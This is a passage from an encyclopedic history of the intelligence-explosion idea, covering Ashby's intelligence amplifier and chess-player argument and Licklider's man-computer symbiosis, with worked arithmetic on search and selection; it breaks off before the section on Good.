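# Ashby, Licklider and Good on machines that surpass human intelligence: the origins of the intelligence-explosion idea

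## Who the three were and what was in dispute by 1960

An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in machine intelligence that some people expect once machines can design better machines than humans can. The British statistician I. J. Good (1916–2009) named the idea in a 1965 monograph. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

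Two other men had already written about thinking that an unaided brain could not do. W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972), an English psychiatrist, argued that a machine can pick out answers its designer could not find. J. C. R. Licklider (1915–1990), an American psychologist, argued that people and computers would do their best thinking together until machines could manage alone. Neither predicted an intelligence explosion. Later writers on the "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence advances beyond what people can predict, have drawn on all three men, though none of the three used the word.

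### Three careers

Ashby trained in medicine and psychiatry, and for years he developed his theory of the brain alone, alongside his hospital work. In a 1944 letter quoted in Husbands and Holland's *The Ratio Club* (2008), a history of a London discussion club he belonged to, he introduced himself as a psychiatrist much interested in mathematics, physics and the nervous system. Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) of his publications begins with work on blood serum and brain anatomy. It later lists an article called "Design for a Brain" in 1948, then a book of the same title and the paper "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?", both in 1952. He also published on a case of catatonia that year. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* and the paper "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" followed in 1956. His time as head of the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol ended badly. According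 to the Science Museum Group's *Ashby, William Ross 1903*, several researchers resigned over his methods, which included hiring private investigators to look into employees' lives. In January 1961 he moved to the University of Illinois and stayed there until he retired.

Licklider came to computers from the study of hearing. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Joseph C. R. Licklider*, he worked at Harvard's Psycho-Acoustics Laboratory from 1941 to 1946, taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1949 to 1957, and then became a vice president of the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman. From 1962 to 1964 he ran a research programme at the US Department of Defense's Advanced Research Projects Agency. Fano, a fellow MIT engineer, writes in his memoir *Joseph Carl Robnett Licklider* that Licklider made a major mark in both psychoacoustics and computer science. *Man-Computer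 Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), the paper people remember him for, reflects both fields, and eight of its 27 references concern speech sounds.

Good took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge under G. H. Hardy, then went to Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. He was the main statistician there under Max Newman and Alan Turing, the mathematician who had laid the theoretical foundations of the digital computer. After the war he worked for British Intelligence and published *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), a book in the Bayesian tradition, which treats a probability as a degree of belief to be revised as new evidence comes in. By the time *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* appeared in 1965, he had posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. He had first presented the paper's material in talks in 1962 and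 1963. He later became a professor of statistics in Virginia.

### Feedback, bits and neural networks

All three drew on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The field was new in the 1940s, and the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in a 1948 book. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the effect of its last action and uses the result to choose the next one. In negative feedback, each correction reduces the gap between the actual state and the desired one, as when a thermostat turns the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one. Licklider borrowed Wiener's illustration of people travelling from Boston to Los Angeles, who rarely write out every turn in advance but keep reducing the amount by which they are "not yet in the smog".

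Husbands and Holland credit Ashby with first proposing, in 1940, that the nervous system is a self-correcting device of this kind, three years before Wiener and his colleagues reached the idea independently. His homeostat was a machine based on this idea, and according to the University of Illinois Archives he tested it successfully in March 1948. It had four electrical units, each with a pivoted magnet, and each unit sent its output to the other three. When a magnet swung too far from its central position, switches changed the machine's settings more or less at random until all four magnets stayed within bounds.

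The bit came from information theory, which the American engineer and mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives. Finding one square among the 64 on a chessboard takes six bits, because six yes-or-no answers are enough if each one halves the remaining squares (2⁶ = 64). Good applied the same measure to statements. If someone gave a statement the probability *p* beforehand and it proves true, it carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a statement with a prior chance of one in eight carries three. Ashby counted problem-solving in bits, and much of his case depends on the counting.

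An artificial neural network is a machine or program made of many simple units modelled loosely on nerve cells. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, giving more weight to those from stronger connections, and fires if the total is high enough. The network learns when experience changes the strengths of its connections, so nobody has to write a rule for every case. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast network of this kind, while Licklider planned for the programmed digital computer.

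### What computers could do by 1960

Licklider's paper is a useful source here because he neither doubted nor promoted thinking machines. His leading example is a program that Herbert Gelernter wrote for the IBM 704 to prove theorems in plane geometry. Licklider reports that it worked about as fast as Brooklyn high-school students and made similar errors. He also cites programs that played chess, proved theorems in logic and recognised patterns, and says that several of these could rival human performance "in restricted areas". That overrated the chess programs of the late 1950s, which played like beginners. He thought that the "general problem solver" of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw, which aimed to apply one method to many kinds of problem, might remove some of the restrictions. Laboratories could recognise naturally spoken decimal digits with 98 per cent accuracy, but could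 not yet handle a vocabulary of 2,000 words.

Ordinary computer use was very different from these demonstrations. A programmer had to foresee every alternative, and if an unforeseen one arose, the process stopped until somebody extended the program. Licklider imagines a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate, then produces a 20-foot sheet of numbers that only suggests a tactic to simulate. On most machines, the electric typewriter was still about the best way for a user to communicate directly with the computer.

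### The designer objection

A common objection to the claim that machines would outthink people was that a machine can do only what its designer puts into it. Ada Lovelace made the classic statement of this objection in 1843, writing about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage never completed. She denied that it had any pretension to originate anything, since it could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good recalls it as a cliché of computing symposia that "a computer will do only what it is programmed to do", with the qualification "except when it goes wrong". Licklider similarly wrote that computers were "single-minded" and constrained by their pre-programming, while people could reprogram themselves as new information came in.

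The objection conflates two claims. A working computer does follow its program, but this is close to trivial and does not establish the much stronger claim that its results can never be better than what the programmer could have produced. For example, someone can write down the rules for long division without knowing the quotient of two given numbers. The hard cases are those where the designer lacks both the answer and a reliable method for finding it.

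Ashby made the objection the subject of his chess paper and argued that a machine could select better than its designer. The psychologist W. E. Hick disputed in print Ashby's claim that random processes can be a source of information. Licklider could grant most of the objection for the time being, because in his partnership people set the goals and judge the results. He expected computers "in due course" to devise their own procedures for reaching stated goals, but he considered the achievements so far to be demonstrations in principle. The objection mattered most to Good, because if a machine cannot go beyond its designer, it cannot design a machine that its designer could not have designed, and his intelligence explosion never starts.

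Good's evidence in 1962 was modest. He says that computers had proved elementary theorems, sometimes with better proofs than the programmers would have thought of, and he gives one about the isosceles triangle. In a triangle AOB with OA equal to OB, the proof compares the triangle with itself read in the opposite order, BOA. OA matches OB, OB matches OA, and the angle between them is common to both, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at A and B must be equal. The proof needs no extra lines. It was not new, since commentators ascribe it to Pappus of Alexandria in the fourth century, but it still has some force against the strong form of the objection because it had not occurred to the programmers. It does little to show that a machine could surpass them in general, and Good concedes that programs had not yet produced much really original thought.

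The nearest earlier discussion is Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), which replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine could answer typed questions as a person would. In reply to Lovelace's objection, Turing wrote that machines surprised him very often, but he admitted that this would not silence a critic, who could attribute the surprise to Turing's own mind. His more substantial proposal was to build a machine like a child's mind and educate it. The teacher would then often be largely ignorant of what went on inside the machine, and would be far from putting in every result by hand.

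Turing went further in two talks of 1951. On BBC radio he said that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say the machine had originated something. In a lecture called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" he said that once machines had begun to think, they would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He did not base this on machines designing their successors, the step on which Good's argument depends. Similar ideas had appeared earlier outside science. Samuel Butler suggested in a newspaper letter of 1863 that machines were evolving into the successors of humankind, and John W. Campbell's stories of the 1930s included machines that build better machines.

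### How far they knew one another

Ashby, Licklider and Good did not form a school, but Ashby and Good both belonged to the Ratio Club, as did Turing. The neurologist John Bates founded this dining club for cybernetics in September 1949. It eventually had 21 members and did not admit professors. Ashby belonged from the start, and Turing joined after the first meeting. In November 1946 Turing had already urged Ashby to run his experiments on the ACE, the computer Turing was then designing, instead of building a special machine. In May 1950 Ashby circulated 28 questions for discussion, including what principles must govern a machine that has to work out its own formulae for prediction.

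Good first attended the club on 7 December 1950, as Bates's guest, to hear Turing speak on "Educating a Digital Computer". Husbands and Holland report that he wrote two days later to apologise for being too vociferous and ask whether he could join. He became the last person to join. The club discussed Ashby's book in November 1952 and heard Good speak on rational judgement in October 1953. Since Ashby rarely missed a meeting, the two men almost certainly knew each other's views at first hand.

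Licklider's connection was slighter. He was among the American guests at a club meeting in September 1955, after a London symposium on information theory, but Husbands and Holland do not say which members were there that evening. The American Society for Cybernetics records that he and Ashby both spoke at the Macy conferences, a series on cybernetics that began in New York in March 1946. Licklider spoke in 1950 on how far one can distort speech before it becomes unintelligible. Ashby came in March 1952, at the invitation of the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, and made two contributions, on homeostasis and on the mechanical chess player.

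The main texts fall in this order:

| Year | Author | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Ashby | "Design for a Brain" (article) |
| 1950 | Turing | "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" |
| 1951 | Turing | Radio talk and "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" |
| 1952 | Ashby | "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?"; *Design for a Brain* (book) |
| 1956 | Ashby | "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier"; *An Introduction to Cybernetics* |
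| 1960 | Licklider | *Man-Computer Symbiosis* |
| 1962 | Good | *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* |
| 1965 | Good | *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* |

Ashby wrote his texts too early to respond to the other two. Licklider cited neither Ashby, though he could have, nor Good, who had so far mentioned the explosion only briefly, in places such as a 1951 book review and a 1959 IBM report. Good's 1962 essay names Turing but neither Ashby nor Licklider. In 1965 Good again left Licklider out, although he remarked that people sometimes call a very close working relationship between men and machines "symbiotic", so Licklider's word had probably reached him, perhaps at second hand. Good preferred "biomechanical", and he traced the idea of a computer as a mathematician's rough paper to something Newman had told him in 1946. The references Licklider and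 Good share are papers on machine learning by R. M. Friedberg and Oliver Selfridge.

The Ratio Club is better represented on Good's reference list, which includes Ashby and five other members. The only work by Ashby on the list is the 1960 edition of *Design for a Brain*. Good cites Donald MacKay's chapter in the 1956 collection *Automata Studies* but not Ashby's paper on the intelligence amplifier, which ends on the page before MacKay's chapter begins.

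## Ashby: a machine can select better than its designer

Ashby answered the objection that a machine cannot outdo its designer by arguing that people can build a machine to find an answer they don't know. He made this argument in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), which Roger Conant reprinted in *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (Conant, 1981). An intelligence amplifier turns a small amount of selection by its designer into a larger amount by the machine. Ashby thought that work on one could start at once. He wanted it mainly for social and economic problems, because he believed that people had built a civilisation they didn't understand and were losing control of it.

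Ashby begins by ruling out the search for a cleverer person. In the psychologist David Wechsler's figures for adults, few people have an IQ above 150 and nobody has one above 200. Ashby compares the search to breeding stronger slaves, which the Romans might have thought of when a job needed more muscle. The large gains came from James Watt's steam engine, which drew on power outside the body. By the 1950s a workman could command a thousand horsepower, although his own muscles supplied only about a tenth of one. Ashby says that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio, 10,000 to 1, would give a brain-worker an IQ of a million. TIME magazine's *Science: Intelligence Amplifier* compared the device to a bulldozer's engine, which amplifies the driver's muscle power.

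An IQ of a million makes no sense as a measurement. Ten thousand times as much horsepower has a clear meaning because horsepower adds up, but an IQ score only places a person relative to other people. This also weakens Ashby's evidence for a ceiling, since psychologists construct the scale so that nearly everyone falls close to 100. His argument needs neither figure, only the modest premise that some problems are too hard for any human and a better unit than IQ, which he takes from information theory.

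### Solving a problem as selecting an answer

Ashby declines to say what intelligence is. People have problems and want answers, so he asks where the answers are, and replies that any long enough random sequence contains all of them. A doodling child might write cos²x + sin²x = 1. This equation has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 letters and signs, there are 50¹³ strings of that length, or about 2⁷³, so 73 binary digits can encode any of them. Ashby then treats a molecule's left or right turns after collisions as binary digits. By his calculation, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air emit the equation in this code over a hundred thousand times a second. The figure is about right, since that much air holds nearly 3 × 10¹⁹ molecules and each collides several billion times a second.

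The air is not a mathematician, because it emits every false equation as readily as the true ones. The child does the same until some experience of mathematics stops the false ones, and then becomes, in Ashby's words, "not more but less productive". Ashby thinks people admire a genius for producing new ideas, when the rare ability is discarding the bad ones. With suitable interpretation, a kaleidoscope, a noisy vacuum tube or the entrails of a sheep will produce any number of new ideas.

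He also finds selection in intelligence tests. In one test, a child sees a toy car, a dog and a shoe in a row. The tester covers the dog, and the child has to pick the right word for it from all possible words. An animal that survives has selected, from everything it might do, actions that keep its food and water within the limits its body can stand. Economic problems often have the same form, because people want an arrangement that keeps certain quantities within set limits.

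On this account, a problem's difficulty can be measured in bits, so picking one equation out of 2⁷³ strings is a selection of 73 bits. But somebody has to define the set of candidates first. The rules of chess do this by determining the legal moves, and so does a rule that an answer must have 13 symbols. There is no such list of the ways people might organise an economy, and in many problems the main work is finding a good way to describe the possible answers. Ashby passes over this quickly when he calls generating ideas easy.

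### Amplification in two stages

The designer objection is that the device can select only what its designer made it to select, so it can do no more than he can. Ashby imagines a medieval engineer who knows levers, cogs and pulleys and argues in the same way that no machine could ever amplify a man's power. The engineer is right about levers, but a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace keeps a whole factory running without breaking any law of physics. His muscles lift the coal, and the burning coal makes the steam that drives the wheels. Each stage conserves energy, but the second draws on energy that the stoker did not supply.

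Ashby looks for the same arrangement in selection. A gardener chooses a sieve, which then picks out the stones. The directors of a firm appoint a personnel manager, who then chooses the staff. Ashby's numerical example is a man who needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. When the man decides on Green, he makes a choice of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, so his one-bit choice has determined a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

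The arithmetic is sound, and it relies on the general principle in information theory that the size of a selection depends on the set it is made from. But the secretary doesn't discover anything, because other people have already compiled the directory that pairs every name with its number. In this respect the directory resembles the coal. An unsolved problem has no such directory, so to get the larger selection there, Ashby needs a process that finds out which candidates are right.

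In Ashby's example, people specify an organisation of society that will be stable with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. They make a selection by choosing these conditions over others. The machine then has to find an organisation that meets them among all the possible ones. Both selections help determine how society is organised, but the machine's is much larger.

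### Selection by equilibrium

Ashby's mechanism joins two systems, X and S. X is whatever people want to change, such as an economy, and S is the selector that the designer builds. Channel G carries information from X to S, and channel U carries the effects of S back to X. A resting state is one in which a system can stay permanently. When two systems act on each other, the whole can rest only in a state where both can rest, so Ashby says each has a "power of veto" over the other's resting states.

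The designer uses the veto to obtain a wanted condition in X, called η (eta). He builds S so that it can rest only while a signal ζ (zeta) is present, and he arranges G so that ζ appears if and only if η holds. As long as η fails, S keeps changing X through U. Once η holds and lasts, S comes to rest and stops changing X. Any permanent state of the whole must therefore include η. The designer specified S, G and the condition, but he never examined the states that S rejected or the one it finally accepted.

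A critic could still say that all the variety in the trials comes from S, and so from the designer. Ashby answers this by connecting S to a random source V, such as a noisy vacuum tube. While ζ is absent, disturbances of endless variety pass from V along U into X, and when ζ appears, S blocks them. He compares the designer to an engineer who lacks the strength to lift ore from the bottom of a mine shaft. The engineer finds a system that runs by itself from one state to another, and couples it to the ore so that the ore has to rise as the system runs down. The amplifier similarly uses the tendency of the whole system to drift until it reaches equilibrium.

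The homeostat, which Ashby had already built, is a small example. Its four units and their needles correspond to X, and a bystander can set the starting connections any way he likes. S is the part that changes the settings, and the condition η is that all four needles are stable at their central positions. Ashby took the settings from a table of random numbers and put the number of combinations at about 300,000. (Each unit had a switch with 25 positions, which gives 25⁴ = 390,625.) He had not foreseen in detail which combinations would restore stability. He called such a system ultrastable because it regulates the conditions of its own stability.

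The homeostat demonstrated in hardware a claim Ashby had made in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947), that a machine can be strictly determinate and still change its own organisation. In *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) he used the same idea to explain how a mechanistic nervous system could produce adaptive behaviour. The homeostat is only slight evidence for amplification. Picking one particular setting out of 300,000 would be a selection of 18 bits, but the machine only has to find a stable setting, and if one in eight were stable, it would have selected just three bits. An engineer could also have wired four magnets to be stable without its help. But the homeostat does show that the mechanism works, and that a designer can obtain a result without having chosen it.

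The general statement is a short theorem. It uses three ingredients:

- The world has possible states ξ, and a test g sorts each of them into γ₁ (unacceptable) or γ₂ (acceptable).
- The selector has possible settings σ, and in each interval of time the current setting determines how the world moves from one state to the next.
- In the same interval the setting itself moves from σ to s(γ, ν, σ), where γ is the result of the test and ν is a random value. For every σ and ν, s(γ₁, ν, σ) ≠ σ and s(γ₂, ν, σ) = σ, so the setting always changes after a failure and never after a success.

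The theorem is that if the process reaches a limit ξ\*, then ξ\* is acceptable, meaning g(ξ\*) = γ₂. To prove this, suppose the world and the selector have settled at (ξ\*, σ\*). The setting then stays at σ\* whatever random value turns up. But if g(ξ\*) were γ₁, the setting would have to change, so g(ξ\*) must be γ₂.

This amounts to little more than saying that if a machine never stops at a wrong answer, any answer it stops at is right. It also requires both the world and the selector to settle. Ashby states the theorem in terms of the world's states alone, but the world might be stuck in a bad state that no setting can change, and then ξ would have a limit while the selector kept changing forever. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an acceptable state exists. If some settings work, and each trial has the same chance *p* of hitting one, the machine will need 1/*p* trials on average,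 which may be very many.

The test is the most demanding part of the design. The designer need not know the answer, but he has to build a device that recognises one, and G has to report it correctly. This is easy with needles. A government can count the unemployed, but the machine would come to rest just as readily if officials redefined unemployment as if people found work. Ashby also mentions keeping international frictions small, where it is hard to say what the instrument would measure. So his argument covers problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, and it leaves open who should decide what counts as a solution.

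### How long the search would take

Ashby devotes the second half of the paper to the objection that the search would never end. Many answers consist of several values. An economic plan, for example, might have to fix the ratio of coal to oil, the yearly investment in heavy industry and the gap between skilled and unskilled wages, among many other values. If an answer has *n* such components with *k* possible values each, and the solver can test only complete combinations, it has *k*ⁿ to search, a number that grows exponentially with *n*.

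Ashby's first illustration, from chess, contains a mistake. He supposes that each side has ten men with six possible moves apiece, and asks how many possibilities a player must search to find the best next two moves, counting two by White and two by Black. He puts the number at 6¹⁰ for each move and 6⁴⁰ in total, which would take a machine nearly a billion billion years at a million a second. That time is consistent with his total, since 6⁴⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³¹ and searching them all would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ years. But 6¹⁰ is the number of ways all ten men could move at once. A chess player moves only one man per turn and so has about 60 moves to choose from. The total is then 60⁴, or about 13 million, which the same machine could search in about 13 seconds.

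The mistake works against Ashby's own case, because it makes the search look harder than it is. Even without the mistake, no machine could go through all the possibilities, because 60 choices per turn over a game of 40 moves by each side give 60⁸⁰, or about 10¹⁴².

Ashby's main example has a thousand components with a hundred possible values each, which gives 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, combinations. Testing one a second would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years, and a device that tested a million every microsecond would still need about 10¹⁹⁸¹. Raw speed is therefore almost useless, and a solution depends on whether the solver can avoid testing most of the combinations. Ashby regards *k*ⁿ as an upper bound and gives several reasons why real problems should fall below it.

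One is the use of models. The solver searches a model that corresponds to the real things and is faster to examine, then translates the result back. The astronomers Le Verrier and Adams found Neptune in this way. They worked out with pencil and paper where an unseen planet would have to be to disturb Uranus as observed. This took months, while a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. Ashby first describes S as coupled to the real economy, but his amplifier could hardly do without a model, because an economic trial may take a year and may ruin people if it fails.

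A model, however, gives right answers only so far as it matches the world. Le Verrier later applied the same method to irregularities in Mercury's motion and predicted another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist. The irregularities appeared because Newton's theory of gravity was not accurate enough so close to the Sun.

Constraints also shorten the search. Any law that relates the components rules out some combinations. Four chair legs moving independently would have 24 degrees of freedom, but joined in a rigid chair they have only six. Continuity is a constraint too. If a small change in a design always makes a small change in its performance, the solver can sample a few points and move towards the best region without testing every design. Ashby says that aircraft designers can find an optimum fairly directly where performance varies smoothly, but have to work harder where it jumps, as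 it does near the speed of sound.

Ashby thought chess might be a misleading test for a mechanical brain, because the value of a position often changes sharply when a rook moves by one square. He added that evolution would have gone much more slowly in a world with less continuity.

Prior knowledge narrows the field in a similar way. In Ashby's example, a searcher is looking for any one of 40 black squares on a board. If they lie at random, he needs about 3.6 trials on average. If he knows that they lie in chequered patches, with all-white patches in between, he can move on to the next patch after two white squares in a row, and the average falls to about 2.4. Saving a third of the trials is useful but far too little against a number like 10²⁰⁰⁰.

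The large saving comes from what Ashby calls selection by components. If the solver can find the right value of each component independently, it has to try *kn* possibilities instead of *k*ⁿ. In the main example, *kn* is 100,000, so the search takes a little over a day at one possibility a second.

Whether a problem allows this depends on how much its parts affect one another. Ashby calls a system reducible if it looks like a single system but has parts that don't affect each other, or parts where the influence runs only one way. He writes each variable's rate of change as a function of all the variables. If one variable has no influence on another's rate of change, the derivative of that rate with respect to the first variable is zero, so a reducible system has blocks of zeros in its table of derivatives (the Jacobian). Many variables also stay constant for long periods, during which they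 carry no influence between parts. A system may therefore split for a time into smaller problems that the solver can handle one after another.

Ashby believed that variables of this kind were common in social and economic systems, but he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately. He drew support from Shannon's work on electrical switching. Shannon calculated that a relay network able to perform every possible function of its inputs would need an absurdly large amount of equipment. Relays were still practical because the functions engineers wanted usually separated into smaller groups of variables. This analogy makes Ashby's hope reasonable, but engineers can often choose functions that separate, while a government has to work with the economy it has. Even Ashby's three sample questions interact, since miners' wages affect the price of coal, which affects the best ratio of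 coal to oil.

The table applies his arithmetic to the thousand components. The rows for pairs and groups of five are intermediate cases that he does not work out.

| What the solver can test separately | Trials or answers needed | Time at one a second |
|---|---|---|
| Only complete combinations | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | about 10¹⁹⁹³ years |
| Independent groups of five components | 2 × 10¹² | about 63,000 years |
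| Independent pairs | 5 million | about 58 days |
| Single components | 100,000 | about 28 hours |
| Any half of the remaining possibilities | about 6,644 | under two hours |

Even small groups of interacting components greatly increase the search time. A computer running a million trials a second would take about 23 days with groups of five and about 300 million years with groups of ten.

The last row is Ashby's lower bound, which he calls "reassuringly low". He imagines an agent A picking one object out of *N* while an informant B signals "reject" or "accept". The signals carry the most information when both are equally likely, so the best procedure is to halve the remaining options with each answer, which finds a chessboard square in six answers. In general, log₂ *N* answers are enough. For 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations that is about 6,644 answers, which is also the number of binary digits needed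 to specify one combination.

It should not reassure anyone about Ashby's machine, because B must be able to say which half contains the answer, while the selector S can only indicate whether the present state is acceptable. If one candidate in a million is right, a rejection provides little more than a millionth of a bit. A test that also registers partial success helps. Ashby seems to have thought more about this later. According to a 1961 entry listed in *Chess*, ashby.info's index to the pages of his journal that mention the game, knowing the goal, and especially intermediate goals, can cut the time of a search "fabulously". In 1956 he cautiously concluded that the exponential bound does not by itself discredit the method, and that only a study of a particular problem can show how long it would take.

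### Where the extra design comes from

Ashby had asked a narrower form of the question four years earlier, in "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" (1952). The journal index lists chess under "information amplifier" in 1951, next to an entry on evolution as an information amplifier. That same year he noted that the staining of tissue for the microscope had developed in an essentially Darwinian way, and he put pastry-making in the same class. In such crafts, people can keep the recipes that work without understanding the chemistry.

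In his Macy conference talk on the subject, Ashby chose the word "outplay" over "beat". He set aside machines that win only by calculating further ahead than their designers. He wanted to know whether a machine could form better judgements than its designer could put into it.

The background to this is the Argument from Design, which infers God's existence from the order in the world. As Conant explains in his introduction to the reprint, that argument takes it as self-evident that a machine cannot show more design than its designer put in. Ashby answers that it can, if the designer builds it to use information from its own experience. The machine's true designer is then the explicit designer together with the environment, which keeps sending the machine information after the explicit designer has finished.

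A chess machine could start with its maker's rules for judging positions and use a random source to alter them slightly. It would then play a series of games with the altered rules, keeping the changes if it won more often and discarding them if it did not. A game that can only end in a win or a loss yields at most one bit of information, so a thousand games can supply up to a thousand bits that did not come from the maker. The machine can get these bits only by playing, so gaining experience takes time, and the lengths of search in the 1956 paper matter here too.

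This accounting partly settles the dispute with Hick over random processes. They are a source of information in Shannon's sense, because nobody can predict their output, but that output doesn't indicate which moves are good. The random source provides the candidates, and the results of the games provide the information about which to keep. Ashby accepted this limit in *What is an Intelligent Machine?* (Ashby, 1961), where he wrote that people and computers alike can select better than chance only because of information they have received and processed. Conant connects the limit with Ashby's law of requisite variety, by which a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it meets.

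Conant considered it a historical fact that computers outplay their programmers, and reported that a program had beaten the world backgammon champion while he was editing the book. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a program may win by calculation alone, a case Ashby had set aside, and in backgammon it may also win by luck with the dice.

Arthur Samuel's draughts program comes closer. Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in 1959 that the program had learned to play a better game than he could by adjusting the weight it gave to features of a position, although he had drawn up the list of features himself. In 2017 the company DeepMind dispensed with such a list in AlphaZero, which received the rules of chess, began with random play and learned from games against itself until it defeated Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. Ashby was therefore right about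 chess, but the rules of chess provide a perfect, ready-made test of success, which his economic problem lacks.

In the 1956 paper, Ashby distinguishes "our problem", which is to design and build the solving-machine, from the machine's problem, which is the one people want it to solve. He never gives the first problem to the machine, so although his amplifier gives people answers they could not have found, they still have to design a better amplifier themselves. In principle somebody could give the machine that problem too, though Ashby does not discuss the possibility. The possible designs for a solver form a set like any other, so the theorem would apply to them if there were a test for a better solver. Such a test would have to try each candidate on hard problems and judge the results, and the number of candidates would be enormous.

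## Licklider: people and computers thinking together

Ashby's amplifier works alone once its designer has built a test for the answer. Licklider wanted people to stay involved throughout, partly because they often can't state a problem properly until they are partway through solving it. He quoted the mathematician Henri Poincaré's remark that the question is "What is the question?" Licklider thought that if people could try out a half-formed idea on the machine and see the result at once, they would find flaws and unexpected consequences while there was still time to change the question. His other main aim was for computers to respond quickly enough to help with decisions that couldn't wait a week for a printout.

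### Between the tool and the automatic machine

Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. In his example, the fig tree cannot reproduce unless the insect *Blastophaga* pollinates it, and the insect's larvae live in the tree's ovaries and depend on them for food. He hoped that brains and computers would form a similarly close union of unlike partners.

Licklider placed human-computer symbiosis between two existing ideas. One was the engineer J. D. North's "mechanically extended man", who supplies all the initiative and judgement while the machine extends his arm or eye. Licklider did not count this as symbiosis because it involves only one organism and its equipment. The other was full automation, which replaces people. Many systems had been meant to be fully automatic but fell short, and their operators did whatever the engineers had failed to automate. Licklider called these systems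 "semi-automatic". They contained both people and computers, but the people were there to help the machine, and nobody had planned their jobs around what people do well.

He was thinking mainly of SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network of computers that processed radar reports for American air defence. In *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, a history of Licklider's work at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), Kita (2003) quotes his complaint in a 1958 report to the Air Force that SAGE was "too much a matter of men aiding the machine". The same report opens with a story in which a president presses a golden button and the computer replies that it is glad he asked that question. But in a 1957 manuscript called "The Truly SAGE System", Licklider kept SAGE's linked computers and display screens and gave them to scientists and engineers, who would each use the system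 in their own way.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He thought it "entirely possible" that machines would outdo the human brain in most of the functions people then considered their own. To avoid arguing with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration [thinking] to machines alone". Before then he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force group had estimated that machines might do significant military thinking alone by 1980. From that date, Licklider allowed five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

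Accounts of Licklider often leave out this concession. Robert Taylor, who later ran the same ARPA office, does not mention it in his preface to Digital Systems Research Center's *In Memoriam* (1990), which reprints the paper and calls it a guide for decades of computer research. Kita quotes it but presents symbiosis mainly as Licklider's case against automation. Licklider made the concession partly to get on with his subject, but he was probably sincere too. The bracketed "other" most naturally means that he counted himself among the enthusiasts, and his 1957 manuscript had already recommended research on artificial intelligence.

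The comparison with the fig tree also fails here, because a computer that can think alone no longer needs its human partner, whereas the tree will always need its insect.

### What one man did with his thinking time

Licklider wanted evidence that computers would help with thinking. Factory managers used time-and-motion studies to record how long workers spent on each movement, but he could find nothing comparable for scientific or technical work. In the spring and summer of 1957, he tried to record what he, as "one moderately technical person", did during the hours he regarded as work.

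Licklider found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, decide or learn something. He spent hours plotting graphs and more hours telling an assistant how to plot them, but saw the relations as soon as the graphs were finished. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the results to comparable form. He then learned what he wanted to know in a few seconds.

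Licklider gave another example in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988). His student Jerry Elkind had measured how people track a moving target by hand and plotted the data on about a hundred sheets of graph paper. They couldn't see any pattern until they marked the points with heavy blobs, laid all the sheets on the floor and looked down from a mezzanine.

The study is very weak as a measurement. Licklider was the only subject, he knew what he was looking for, and he admits that the sampling was inadequate. He hoped his results were not typical but feared they were. He gives no table of hours and no rule for deciding where preparation ends and thinking begins. Someone who plots a graph by hand may also be thinking about which quantities to compare, and the study would count that as clerical work. The recording also interfered with the work, because he soon noticed that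 he was mainly keeping records, and he had to abandon the detail he had planned.

Even so, the figure is useful for estimating what such a partnership could achieve. Licklider does not do the following calculation, which is only an illustration. Suppose that preparation takes up 85 per cent of the time spent on a task and that a machine makes it instantaneous. The remaining 15 per cent takes as long as before, so the person can finish at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as many tasks in the same time. If the machine speeds up preparation by a factor *s*, the gain is 1/(0.15 + 0.85/*s*). The table shows how much the gain depends on the share of time spent on preparation, which Licklider measured only roughly.

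| Share of time spent on preparation | Gain if preparation is ten times faster | Gain if preparation takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
| 85% | 4.3 times | 6.7 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

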